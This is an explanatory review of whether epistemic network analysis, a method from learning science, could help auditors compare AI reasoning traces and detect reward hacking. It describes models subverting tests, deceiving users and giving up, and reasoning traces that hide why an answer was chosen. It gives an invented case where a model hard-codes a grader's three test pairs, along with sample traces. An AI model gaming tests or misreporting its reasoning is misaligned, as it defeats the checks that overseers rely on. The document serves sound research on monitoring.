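# Auditing AI reasoning traces with networks of co-occurring ideas

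## Reasoning traces and the method proposed for reading them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. Researchers call this working a reasoning trace or chain of thought. It may take a few lines for a school arithmetic problem and thousands of words, including false starts, checks and changes of plan, for a hard programming task.

Epistemic network analysis (ENA) comes from the study of how people learn. A researcher labels the ideas in a transcript, counts how often each pair of labels occurs close together, and draws the counts as a network. Statistical tests can then compare networks, such as those of two groups of students. A reasoning trace is also a sort of transcript, so an auditor (anyone whose job is to check how an AI system behaves) might use ENA to compare how two models reason, or to find traces in which a model exploits a flaw in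 its task, though it is an open question whether this would work.

### How traces grew long, and why people read them

Chain of thought started as a prompting technique. According to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a study of traces on grade-school mathematics, it became popular after Wei and colleagues showed in 2022 that eliciting step-by-step solutions substantially improved performance on a range of reasoning tasks. The usual explanation is that a language model has a fixed depth of computation for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. A model that must answer immediately is limited to that depth, but if it writes intermediate steps first, each new token can build on the ones before it.

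Researchers then began training models on reasoning traces. In STaR, a procedure also from 2022, Zelikman and colleagues had a model write traces for a set of problems, kept the traces that ended in the correct answer, trained the model on those, and repeated the cycle. Today's reasoning models are trained with a related procedure, reinforcement learning on problems whose results a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution or a piece of code with a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, the program scores each one, and training makes the kind of text that led to high scores more likely.

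This training produces long traces without anyone having to ask for them. On a hard problem, an attempt that checks an intermediate result or backs out of a dead end is more likely to reach the right answer, so training reinforces these behaviors, which make traces longer. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025) cites OpenAI's o1 and the open-source DeepSeek-R1 as examples of the shift to long, explicit traces. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) allowed its models up to 16,000 tokens per problem, which is more than ten thousand English words.

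Auditors read reasoning traces because models sometimes write in them that they are about to misbehave. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that monitoring traces let the company detect models subverting tests in coding tasks, deceiving users, and giving up when a problem was too hard. Traces are too long for human staff to read them all, so developers use a trace monitor, which is a language model that judges whether a trace shows misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists reward hacking and sabotage among the behaviours such a monitor should flag.

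A monitor of this kind judges a single trace. A developer with ten thousand traces from last month's model and ten thousand from this month's may instead want to know how the reasoning has changed. Average length and accuracy are easy to compute but do not show this. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) notes that it is hard to get past such surface statistics because it is still unclear which parts of a trace amount to understanding the problem, exploring, executing a plan or verifying a result. A method for comparing coded transcripts might fill this gap.

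### Reward hacking, faithfulness and activations

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, describe it more generally as misbehaviour that arises from flaws or misspecifications in a system's learning objective. For example, a model might be asked to write a function that returns the number of days between two dates, which a scoring program then tests on three pairs of dates. If the model writes a function that only recognises those three pairs and returns the expected numbers, it passes every test but doesn't work for any other pair.

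*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), which examines shortcuts on science benchmarks, conjectures that training produces this behavior when the reward depends only on whether the final answer matches. A model that guesses an answer and then checks that it fits will sometimes be rewarded, while a model that gives up never will. The reward is the same whether the model derived the correct answer or searched for it. The paper does not claim to have shown that this is the cause, and it names a controlled training experiment as the natural follow-up.

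Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects the factors and steps that produced the answer. An unfaithful trace may omit something that influenced the answer, or give a plausible rationale for a conclusion the model reached another way. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) cites evidence for both, and notes that how much models rely on their stated reasoning varies with the task and the model's size. In the date example, the trace might justify a lookup table by its speed when the model chose it because the test file was present, so an auditor who believed the stated reason would miss the hack.

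Activations are the numbers that a neural network computes internally while it processes text. Methods that read them do not have to rely on what the model wrote. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025), for example, splits the activations of a reward model (a model that scores another model's reasoning steps) into interpretable features, then looks for features whose values differ between steps labelled as reward hacking and normal steps. ENA can take any data that researchers have coded, but when they apply it to a reasoning trace, the codes describe only what the model wrote. If that text is misleading, the ENA network built from it will be too.

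### From epistemic frames to epistemic networks

David Williamson Shaffer, a learning scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, developed epistemic frame theory to explain what it takes for a person to think like a member of a profession. A profession has characteristic skills, knowledge, values and identity, along with an epistemology, which here means its accepted ways of making and justifying decisions. According to the theory, an expert must not only have these elements but also connect them in the way that the profession does.

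Two students in an urban planning course might each mention pollution figures ten times and zoning rules ten times. One recites the figures on Monday and the rules on Tuesday, while the other uses the figures to argue for changing the rules. A count of topics gives both students the same score, but only the second is beginning to reason as a planner would. *Analyzing STEM Thinking and Learning* (2011), a notice from the Wisconsin Center for Education Research, drew the same contrast when it said the new assessment focused on whether and how students link the elements of a profession into a coherent way of thinking, rather than on whether they had mastered particular facts.

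In the first paper on ENA, published in 2009, Shaffer and eight co-authors presented it as a prototype for educational assessment. They reasoned that because digital learning environments record much of what students do and say, an assessment could look at performance in context instead of testing isolated skills. Shaffer and Ruis (2023) describe how rough that version was in *Is QE Just ENA?* The researchers coded turns of talk and linked two codes whenever both occurred within the same strip of activity, a concept from the sociologist Erving Goffman. They used existing social network analysis tools for the drawing and statistics. The layout algorithm was non-deterministic, so the same code could appear in a different place each time, which made it hard to compare two networks side by side.

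Most of ENA's distinctive features came later. In 2012, researchers proposed compressing each network into a point in a shared space and aligning those points with the network drawings. The moving window, added in 2016, treats codes as connected only if they occur within a short stretch of neighbouring talk. The later versions also keep every code in the same position in every network of an analysis, so readers can easily see which links are thicker in one network than in another. Shaffer and Ruis illustrate this with Shakespeare. *Hamlet* and *Romeo and Juliet* are both about love and death, so a list of themes would hardly tell them apart. In the networks, those themes connect more strongly to men in *Hamlet* and to women in *Romeo and Juliet*.

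A network of codes records which labels appeared near each other in a transcript. Treating it as a picture of someone's thinking requires a reason to believe that ideas which occur together in talk are connected in the mind. This step deserves more scrutiny than the drawing of the network. Shaffer and Ruis, in *Epistemic Network Analysis*, a worked example published in 2017, take as a premise that co-occurrence within a segment of discourse is a good indicator of cognitive connection, particularly when it is frequent. The premise is about people, and it is plausible enough for students solving a problem together in a chat room.

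ENA belongs to a wider approach called quantitative ethnography. Ethnographers study a community by closely interpreting what its members say and do, and quantitative ethnography adds statistical models to that interpretation. Kleinman used the phrase in the 1980s for a collection of scaling and measurement techniques, but its present sense dates from Shaffer's 2017 book *Quantitative Ethnography*, which builds up to ENA in its penultimate chapter. In practice, quantitative ethnography and ENA are hard to separate. By Shaffer and Ruis's count, 14 of the 25 posters at the field's first conference in 2019 used ENA, as did 17 of 19 at the third. ENA has also spread beyond the conference. *Finding the Connections* (2024), a review of ENA in science education, found two journal studies up to 2018 and seventeen from 2019 to 2023.

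These numbers are small, and the research community behind them is close-knit. At the third conference, 13 of the 27 full papers had at least one author with a present or past affiliation to the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Much of the case for ENA, even for analyzing human talk, therefore comes from people with ties to the university where its inventors work, though this doesn't count against the mathematics.

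### A classroom example

RescuShell is an online simulation in which students work as interns at a fictitious company and solve an engineering design problem in teams, talking by chat. One dataset from it covers 48 students, of whom 26 were doing their first such internship and 22 had already completed a different one. Researchers marked each chat message for the presence or absence of six codes: data, technical constraints, performance parameters, requests from clients and consultants, design reasoning, and collaboration. ENA then produced one network per student.

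On average, the novices made more connections involving technical constraints and collaboration, while the experienced students more often connected design reasoning with performance parameters. This suggests that students who had already done an internship needed less effort to organise the team and learn the basics, and had more left for the design. The two groups were almost two standard deviations apart along the main axis of the comparison, but the analysts had chosen that axis to separate them. The students' positions did not predict how much their confidence in engineering changed during the simulation.

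An auditor would like to have this sort of result for two versions of a model. But the example does not show whether analyzing connections was necessary to separate the groups. Other things equal, a student who talks about design reasoning more often will also connect it to other codes more often, so simply counting how often each code appears might also have separated them. The case for ENA is strongest when two groups use the same codes about equally often but combine them differently.

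### Can a method built for human talk characterize model reasoning?

ENA's developers have never confined it to classrooms. In *A Tutorial on Epistemic Network Analysis*, Shaffer, Collier and Ruis (2016) wrote that they first built it to model the connections in complex thinking, but that it suits any system of dynamic relationships among "a relatively small, fixed set of elements". A reasoning trace can meet that condition. For example, an auditor might define a dozen codes, such as "restates the problem", "checks the result" or "refers to the tests", and record which ones apply to each sentence. In the date example, the auditor would hope to find that references to the tests are connected with checking in honest traces and with special treatment of particular inputs in hacked ones.

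The calculations work the same way on reasoning traces, but the assumption that ideas mentioned together are linked in the mind is harder to justify for a language model than for a student. When a student keeps bringing up two ideas together, a teacher has other evidence that the student has linked them, including what is known about how people learn, what the student does next, and what the student says when asked. There is less evidence of this kind for a language model, and research on whether reasoning traces faithfully reflect a model's reasoning gives some reason for doubt.

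The question has a modest version, about the text, and an ambitious one, about the model. The modest version is whether ENA networks reliably distinguish the traces of different models, of successive stages of training, or of honest and hacked solutions. The ambitious version is whether differences between the networks correspond to differences in how the model arrived at its answers. A positive answer to the first would be useful even if the answer to the second were negative, because a method can detect a difference without explaining what produced it. Some social scientists already limit themselves to the text. *From Bias to Social Epistemology*, a conference paper from August 2026, treats the reasoning that GPT and Gemini produce about five decades of American survey data as material for interpretation, and expressly does not claim access to the models' internals.

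There is little direct evidence on either version, and most of it comes from two neighbouring lines of work. In one, researchers apply ENA to text that AI systems wrote for others to read. *How Real Is AI Tutoring?* (2025) used it to compare simulated tutoring dialogues with human ones, and *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025) built networks from the combined utterances of 79 learners and their AI assistants. The study closest to the present question is *From Diagnosis to Redesign* (Khatri, Cusimano and colleagues, 2026), which applied ENA to debates among five language-model agents scoring essays.

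In the other line, researchers code reasoning traces but analyse the codes by other means. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* labelled DeepSeek-R1's traces using a theory of how people solve mathematics problems. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) applied the same cognitive codes to human and model traces and related the resulting structures to correctness. *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (2026) estimated how likely each kind of reasoning action is to follow another. These studies make it credible that codes can capture structure in traces, but they leave open whether undirected co-occurrence networks summarise that structure well.

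Nobody seems to have combined the two lines of research. Ten searches on 6 December 2026 (six on the main preprint server for computer science and four on the open web) paired "epistemic network analysis" or "quantitative ethnography" with terms such as "chain-of-thought", "reasoning traces", "reward hacking" and "LLM agents". They also covered the ordered and transition variants of the method. The searches found the debate study by Khatri and colleagues, which notes that ENA "has not been widely applied to AI-generated discourse", but no study that tests ENA on the traces of a single model or uses it to detect reward hacking.

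The search may have missed relevant work, and this gap may close soon. Several papers in *Advances in Quantitative Ethnography* (2026), the proceedings of the field's 2025 conference, already use language models, but as assistants that code human data or help draft codebooks. The call for the next conference, ICQE (2026), scheduled for 9 to 13 November in Hiroshima, invited extensions of the field's techniques to new types of data, and a paper presented there might not yet have been online a month later.

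## Coding a trace: segments, codebooks and coders

ENA takes as input a table with a row for each segment of the trace and a column for each code. Each cell is 1 if the code applies to the segment and 0 if it doesn't. To build this table, an auditor decides where to cut the trace and which codes to look for, and then a person or a language model applies the codes to each segment.

Here are four invented sentences from a model working on the date function described earlier:

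| Segment | Restates the task | Plans | Refers to the tests | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I need to return the number of days between two dates. | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| I'll convert both dates to day counts and subtract. | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The test file has only three pairs, so I'll return those numbers directly. | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Let me make sure 28 February to 1 March gives 2 in a leap year. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

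The third sentence gets two 1s because it refers to the tests and announces what the model will do. After this step, ENA uses only the 1s and 0s. If the model had written that returning the three numbers directly would be cheating, that sentence would also get a 1 for "refers to the tests". An auditor who wants to know whether the model adopted the shortcut or rejected it needs a separate code for each.

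### Where to cut

*Segmenting the Data*, a textbook chapter on analysing language, treats segmentation as a separate step before coding. The researcher picks a unit, such as the sentence, the clause or the topic, and defines it independently of the codes. Otherwise coders could draw the boundaries around whatever they hope to find.

The message is the obvious unit in a chat log because the speaker decided where it ended, but a monologue has no such boundaries. *Exploring the Effects of Segmentation on Semi-Structured Interview Data*, by Zörgő, Swiecki and Ruis, describes this difficulty for interviews, where a person may cover several topics in one long answer. Two researchers separately marked where the topic shifted, and their divisions often differed substantially. In one excerpt, one researcher marked ten stretches and the other marked four.

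A reasoning trace is also a monologue, but it has sentences and paragraphs. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* coded both, because a model that spends several paragraphs checking an answer will also plan and calculate along the way. A sentence in such a passage can be coded "plan" while its paragraph is coded "verify." *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* kept only the sentence level, because a uniform unit makes it easier to compare many models. It presents this choice as a trade-off, not as the better way to code.

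Sentences can also be too coarse. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) splits a sentence when its clauses serve different purposes, as when a model states a value for x and adds that it should double-check. Splitting matters for ENA if each segment can have only one label, as in both Schoenfeld studies, because two codes can then never occur in the same segment. Every connection has to come from neighbouring segments, so the results depend more on the choice of window, which the next section covers.

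Zörgő, Swiecki and Ruis measured how much one kind of segmentation decision matters. They used 26 interviews in which patients in Budapest explained how they chose between conventional and alternative medicine, and coded each sentence for six theories of what causes illness, such as genes, diet or stress. They then grouped the same coded sentences in three ways, allowing connections across the whole interview, only within topics as one researcher had divided them, or only within topics as a second researcher had. Combining each grouping with three rules for counting connections gave nine versions of each patient's network. They chose the version that best matched their own reading of the interviews as the standard, and correlated each patient's connection strengths in that version with those in each of the other eight.

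On average the networks changed little. None of the eight versions had a mean correlation with the standard significantly below .90. This does not establish that the correlations were above .90, especially with 26 patients, but every confidence interval stayed above .70.

Individual networks changed much more. The correlation was below .90 in 97 comparisons, nearly half of the 208 possible with 26 patients and eight versions. In some it was as low as .20. One patient, who spoke 2,126 sentences, mentioned a cause of illness only about once every 41 sentences. When the researchers counted connections only within four sentences, this patient's link to the immune system disappeared, along with some others. Another patient mentioned a cause about once every eight sentences and had much the same network in every version.

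If traces are like interviews in this respect, a comparison of a thousand traces from each of two models would probably hold under a different grouping, but a verdict on a single trace might not. The verdict is most likely to change when the trace is long and the important codes are rare, as in a trace that mentions the test file twice in 500 sentences. Before flagging a trace like this, an auditor should rebuild its network under other reasonable groupings and check whether the result holds. The interview study did not vary the size of the coded segment, so it does not show how much the results would change if an auditor coded paragraphs instead of sentences.

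### Where the codes come from

An auditor can borrow codes from a theory, develop them by reading traces, or have an algorithm group similar segments.

The best-developed borrowed codebook comes from Alan Schoenfeld, who studied hundreds of hours of recordings of students thinking aloud while they solved unfamiliar mathematics problems. He divided their work into episodes such as reading, planning and verifying. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* turned these episodes into seven sentence labels. The examples below come from its guidebook, some of them shortened:

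| Label | The sentence... | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read | repeats the question | "The question asks us to find the value of x..." |
| Analyze | recalls theory or deduces a relationship | "According to the Pythagorean theorem..." |
| Plan | announces the next step | "Next, we will differentiate both sides of the equation..." |
| Implement | carries out the plan | "Substituting x = 3 into the equation, we get..." |
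| Explore | tries out an idea without committing to it | "Maybe we can try substituting different values for x..." |
| Verify | judges whether a result is correct | "Let me double-check my calculations..." |
| Monitor | pauses or hesitates | "But wait, hold on." |

*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* added an eighth label, Answer, for sentences in which the model commits to a final solution.

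Much of the guidebook deals with borderline cases. A quick arithmetic check in the middle of a calculation counts as Analyze, not Verify. "Wait" alone is Monitor, but "Wait, let me make sure" is Verify. Some rules are hard to reconcile. Under the guidebook, Analyze does not involve concrete calculation, yet calculating a line's slope counts as Analyze. Coders can learn such rules and apply them consistently, but a reader who sees a thick line between Analyze and Verify in a network may not guess what the labels cover.

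Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, developed their codes by reading traces. Ten language models had used adolescents' private Instagram messages to predict the adolescents' answers to questionnaires about their social lives and well-being. Two annotators read pilot traces and met four times to merge overlapping codes and settle the boundaries between codes. The resulting 15 codes are specific to this task. Listing messages sent after midnight counts as locating evidence. Concluding that the person often messages late at night counts as interpreting the evidence, and adding that the person is distressed about their sleep also counts as inferring a mental state. The codes draw distinctions that Schoenfeld's labels would blur, but they would be of little use for coding a trace about a geometry problem.

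In automatic clustering, an algorithm represents each segment as a list of numbers and groups segments whose numbers are similar, without starting from a theory or a close reading. This takes little work and could reveal a habit that nobody thought to look for. But the clusters have no names, and they may follow the subject matter (say, geometry versus algebra) instead of what the model is doing. Eagan, Brohinsky and colleagues (2020) point out in *Testing the Reliability of Inter-Rater Reliability* that anyone who wants to interpret automatic categories must eventually compare them with human judgement. A later section covers a study that clusters many traces.

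Borrowed codes are not enough to identify reward hacking. Schoenfeld's students had no test file to exploit, so his labels do not distinguish a plan to solve the problem from a plan to get a high score without solving it. An auditor would have to develop additional codes by reading traces that contain reward hacking, then test them on traces that were not used to write the codebook.

### Measuring agreement

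Two people who apply the same codebook will disagree about some segments. The percentage on which they agree is a poor measure for rare codes, because two coders who almost never use a code will agree almost everywhere that it is absent. Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders look for "checks the result" in 100 sentences. Both mark 15 of them, each marks 5 that the other doesn't, and both leave 75 unmarked. They agree on 90 sentences, so observed agreement is .90. Each coder marked 20 percent of the sentences. If they had done so at random, both would have marked .2 × .2 = .04 of the sentences and both would have left .8 × .8 = .64 unmarked, so chance agreement is .68. Kappa is therefore (.90 − .68) / (1 − .68), or about .69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better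 than chance.

With a rarer code, two coders might both mark the same 5 sentences, each mark 5 more that the other does not, and both leave 85 unmarked. They still agree on 90 of the 100 sentences, but chance agreement rises to .82 and kappa falls to .44.

In an extreme case from *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts reviewed the labels that a language model had given to 25 traces. They agreed with each other 92.6 percent of the time, but their kappa was .067. The paper attributes the low value to the experts judging nearly all the labels correct, and also reports a version of kappa that adjusts for such imbalance. This explanation is correct but incomplete, because the low kappa also suggests that the experts seldom agreed about which few labels were wrong. An auditor looking for rare events needs agreement on those few labels.

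Another problem is that coders usually check their agreement on a small sample and assume that it holds for the rest of the data. In *Can We Rely on IRR?*, Eagan, Rogers and colleagues (2017) simulated this practice with a passing mark of .65, a common threshold for kappa. A false positive was a sample that passed when agreement across the full dataset was below .65. The false-positive rate was above 5 percent in 38 of 42 combinations of sample size and code frequency. With a sample of 200, it was about 6 percent for a code that applied to half the data, 18 percent for a code that applied to a twentieth, and 36 percent for a code that applied to a hundredth.

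Shaffer's rho is a test designed to control this error. The software package *Rho for Inter Rater Reliability* (2022) generates many simulated datasets in which the true kappa is below the chosen threshold, then draws a sample from each and calculates its kappa. Rho is the proportion of these samples whose kappa is at least as high as the one the real coders achieved. If rho is below .05, the coders can conclude that their agreement would probably stay above the threshold if they coded everything. The test also works when coders add extra segments that are likely to contain a rare code, which saves them from reading thousands of irrelevant sentences.

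*A Less Overconservative Method for Reliability Estimation for Cohen's Kappa*, by He, Baker and colleagues, argues that the case against small samples is too strict because it treats a measured kappa of .71 as equally mistaken whether the true value is .69 or .30. In their simulations, when the true kappa was .6, only about 3 percent of 200-item samples had a measured kappa above .7.

This is a fair point about common codes, but He and colleagues generated data in which each code applied to about half the items. Real codes are usually much rarer. Eagan, Brohinsky and colleagues report that nearly three quarters of the codes used in their laboratory apply to less than a tenth of the data. Codes for reward hacking would probably be even rarer, so an auditor has good reason to use rho or a much larger sample.

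Traces supply plenty of sentences, but those sentences may cover few problems. The 7,067 sentences that humans coded for *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* come from solutions to only nine problems. Sentences about the same problem resemble each other, so such a sample gives less assurance about new problems than the same number of sentences drawn from more problems would.

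### Language models as coders

That study then labeled 410,991 sentences, far more than people could code by hand. Language models have to do most of the labeling at this scale, so it is important that their labels agree with those of human coders.

Several studies allow comparison with agreement between humans. Lee and colleagues labelled the function of each step in a trace. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark that inserts flawed reasoning and examines how a model continues, had coders identify the position each passage takes and whether it explicitly points out the flaw. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) assigned one label to a whole trace, according to whether the model mainly tries to solve the problem or concludes that it is unsolvable.

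| Study | Coding decision | Between humans | Model against humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* | solves or declares unsolvable | κ = .96 | κ = .94 |
| *RFEval* | position taken | κ = .921 | κ = .921 |
| *RFEval* | spots the flaw | κ = .700 | κ = .703 |
| Lee and colleagues | function of each step | α = .885 | F1 = .865 |

Krippendorff's alpha (α) is similar to kappa, but F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the true labels that it finds, so the two figures in the last row are not directly comparable. In the other rows, the model agrees with humans about as well as humans agree with each other, and agreement depends more on the question than on who answers it. Lee and colleagues also gave their human coders a trace that one of the researchers had already divided into steps, so their alpha doesn't reflect any disagreement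 about where to divide it.

Results for the Schoenfeld labels are somewhat lower. In *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, four language models reached kappas between .76 and .83 against human labels, with GPT-5 highest and GPT-4.1 almost level. Current leading models may do better. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* found that fuller instructions improved accuracy. GPT-4.1 labelled 59.5 percent of sentences correctly with a basic prompt, and 68.1 percent with the guidebook and some examples. On a test subset of the same data it reached 80.5 percent, with a kappa of .764, and the paper doesn't explain why that subset was so much easier. The paper says its human annotators trained until they reached a certain level of agreement, but it doesn't state how well they agreed.

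GPT-4.1's errors on that subset were biased toward the Verify label. It labelled about 28 percent of the sentences Verify, while humans gave that label to about 20 percent. Roughly a third of the model's Verify labels went to sentences that humans had coded differently, mostly as Analyze or Implement. An auditor who used this coder without checking its labels would find more verification in the traces than a human reader would.

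Agreement figures are less informative when one coder sees the other's labels first. Ding and colleagues' two annotators independently coded 6,658 sentences and reached a kappa of .865 on the sentences' main functions and .753 on an optional second code. GPT-5.6 Sol then proposed labels for the remaining traces, and a human checked every label, correcting it where necessary. The kappa between the proposed and corrected labels was .91, but the human saw the model's labels first and may have let doubtful ones stand. Ding and colleagues therefore call this figure "workflow concordance".

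Two models can also agree and both be wrong, for example if both mistake confident wording for good reasoning. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate 60 traces of AI agents doing scientific work. Their agreement ranged from an alpha of .63 for correctness to .82 for the agent's level of autonomy. The paper describes these ratings as a stand-in for a planned study with human experts.

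### How errors compound

A connection needs two codes, so a coder who misses either code misses the connection. If a coder detects each code 85 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, the coder will detect both codes in about 72 percent (.85 × .85) of the cases where they occur together. With a detection rate of 95 percent per code, the coder would find about 90 percent of the true connections, and with 70 percent, only 49 percent.

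False connections are a worse problem when a code is rare. Suppose an auditor is interested in the link between two codes in 1,000 stretches of text. "Plans" applies to 200 stretches, and "refers to the tests" applies to only 10 of those 200 and to no others. The coder detects each code 85 percent of the time, and wrongly marks each code in 3 percent of the stretches that lack it. It would find about 7 of the 10 real connections and add nearly 6 false ones, so almost half of the connections it reported between the two codes would be false.

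Coding errors are more likely to ruin a comparison between models when they affect one model's traces more than the other's. If the coder misses the same share of connections in both models' traces, both networks will have weaker connections, but the contrast between them may survive. If one model writes "let me verify" before every calculation and the coder counts the phrase as checking, the coder will record a difference in checking that doesn't exist. This can happen even when average agreement is high, so an auditor should measure agreement separately for each model or training stage.

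In *The Binary Replicate Test*, Eagan, Swiecki and colleagues offer a way to measure how much coding error a particular ENA result can tolerate. They took data from the RescuShell engineering internship and randomly reversed between 5 and 10 percent of the entries for each code, creating 5,000 altered datasets at each error level. They then rebuilt the networks and checked whether novices still differed significantly from experienced students and whether individual students kept roughly the same positions. An auditor could do the same with coded traces. But the test assumes random errors, so it would not detect a coder that consistently mistakes calculation for verification.

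### Does "verify" mean the same thing in a model's trace?

Coders can agree perfectly on a label that misdescribes what the model is doing. Eagan, Brohinsky and colleagues note that agreement in applying a code is only a proxy for agreement about the concept. Schoenfeld's code "verify" described students who were testing their work, but a language model may have learned to write the words that accompany testing without testing anything.

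Some evidence suggests that the "verify" label covers different things. Lee and colleagues cite earlier studies in which most checks of a finished solution restated the original answer, whether or not it was correct. In their own data, models checked intermediate steps about 19 times per trace, compared with 6 times for final answers, and their corrections to those steps were more likely to be right than the originals. A single "verify" code would group checks that fix mistakes with checks that mostly don't. Ding and colleagues avoid this by using one code for going back to verify or correct earlier reasoning and another for reassurance without a substantive check.

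Researchers can also easily overestimate how well a human theory fits. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* describes model traces as well aligned with Schoenfeld's episodes, but its coders had to give every sentence one of seven labels, so any trace would have come out as a sequence of episodes. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* offers as further support that sentences with different labels use different words, with "maybe" typical of Explore. The vocabulary differs partly because the earlier guidebook told coders to look for "maybe" when applying that label.

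Arguably, a code is useful to an auditor even if its human meaning doesn't match what happens inside the model, as long as coders apply it reliably and it predicts something the auditor can check independently. For example, the auditor can check whether a program fails on tests the model never saw. If connections between "verify" and "refers to the tests" are much more common in traces that lead to hacked programs, they can help the auditor find such programs.

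This reply works if the question is only whether networks can be used to tell traces apart, and if someone tests the prediction on models other than the one that suggested it. A phrase that goes with hacking in one model may be a harmless habit in another. The reply does not justify taking a thicker line to "verify" to mean that a model has become more careful. A plainer label, such as "uses checking language", would make that mistake less likely.

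## From coded segments to a network

Once every segment is coded with 1s and 0s, the rest of ENA is arithmetic. *The Mathematical Foundations of Epistemic Network Analysis* (Bowman, Swiecki and colleagues, 2021) was the first publication to set out that arithmetic in full. By then, researchers had used ENA for more than a decade, in more than 300 published studies.

Two invented traces illustrate the method. Each has eight segments, with one code per segment. The codes are P (analysing the problem), G (mentioning the grader, the program that scores the answer), S (special-casing an input) and V (verifying).

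Trace A: P S P S G V G V

Trace B: G S G S P V P V

In the date task, trace A might come from a model that works out the leap-year rule, writes a special case for 29 February, and then checks its output against the format the grader expects. Trace B might come from a model that reads the grader's three test pairs and writes a special case for each, then analyses and verifies a general method that it never uses. An auditor would want to tell these traces apart, but can't do so by counting codes, because every code appears exactly twice in both.

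### Counting connections

ENA slides a window of size w along the trace, covering the current segment and the w − 1 segments before it. At each position, it counts two codes as connected if both are in the current segment, or if one is in the current segment and the other is elsewhere in the window. It doesn't count pairs in which both codes are in earlier segments, which prevents double counting as the window moves (Siebert-Evenstone, Arastoopour Irgens and colleagues, *In Search of Conversational Grain Size*, 2017).

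In symbols, let x(t, i) be 1 if segment t has code i, and 0 otherwise. Let y(t, i) be 1 if code i appears anywhere in the w − 1 segments before t. Segment t then connects codes i and j if

x(t, i)·x(t, j) + x(t, i)·y(t, j) + y(t, i)·x(t, j) > 0

and the connection count v(i, j) is the number of segments for which this holds. A segment adds at most 1 to each pair, even if a code appears several times in the window. This is called binary or presence-or-absence counting.

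ENA ignores the order of the codes in a pair and doesn't pair a code with itself, so n codes give n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Four codes give 6 pairs, and the six codes of the RescuShell data give 15. A dozen codes would give 66, most of which would not occur in a short trace.

With a window of two, each segment connects only to the one before it. Reading along trace A gives PS, SP, PS, SG, GV, VG and GV. Ignoring direction, the counts for both traces are:

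| | P–G | P–S | P–V | G–S | G–V | S–V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Trace B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Each row is a connection vector. Special-casing co-occurs mostly with problem analysis in trace A and mostly with the grader in trace B, a difference the code frequencies did not show.

A window of one segment would have produced no connections, because no segment here has two codes. According to its manual, rENA, the R package for running ENA, has a default window size of 1. An auditor who gave each sentence a single Schoenfeld label and kept the default would therefore get empty networks.

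### Making long and short traces comparable

A trace of 800 segments will have far more connections than one of eight, even if the model reasons in the same way. ENA therefore divides each connection vector by its length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

v* = v / |v|, where |v| = √(Σ v(i, j)²)

Trace A has a length of √(3² + 1² + 3²) = √19, or about 4.36, and trace B has the same length. Dividing trace A's entries by this length gives .69 for P–S, .23 for G–S, .69 for G–V and 0 for the rest.

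The cosine similarity of two normalized vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is 1 if two traces have the same connections in the same proportions and 0 if they have none in common. Traces A and B share only P–S and G–S, so their similarity is (3 × 1 + 1 × 3) / 19 = 6/19, or about .32.

Normalization discards the amount of reasoning. Shaffer, Eagan and colleagues (2022), in *Zero Re-centered Projection*, imagine two characters in a play who have the same coded lines, except that one repeats each line 50 times. That character's vector is 50 times as long as the other's, but normalization makes the two identical. Likewise, a model whose traces became ten times longer after training could have the same network as before.

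Sometimes the auditor cares about the amount of coded material. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From GenAI Virtual Patient Dialogue Logs to Teacher-Interpretable Process Evidence*, analysed 1,030 consultations in which medical students questioned a chatbot that played a patient. In the first week, consultations that teachers rated highly averaged 103 coded turns, against 77 for the others. The number of routine questions differed between the groups in all five weeks of the study, but their share of turns differed in only one. Highly rated consultations generally contained more questions about the details of a symptom, but after adjustment for consultation length, a higher share of such questions went with a lower score. An auditor who reports only normalized networks would miss such differences in amount, so it makes sense to report the number of segments and the raw connection counts as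 well.

Normalized strengths also depend on each other. Suppose a later version of the model behind trace A makes six more G–V connections and changes nothing else. The counts become P–S 3, G–S 1 and G–V 9, and the length of the vector rises to √91, about 9.54. The normalized P–S connection falls from .69 to .31, even though the model connected special-casing inputs with problem analysis as often as before. When a line in a network gets thinner, the auditor has to check the raw counts before concluding that the model makes that connection less often.

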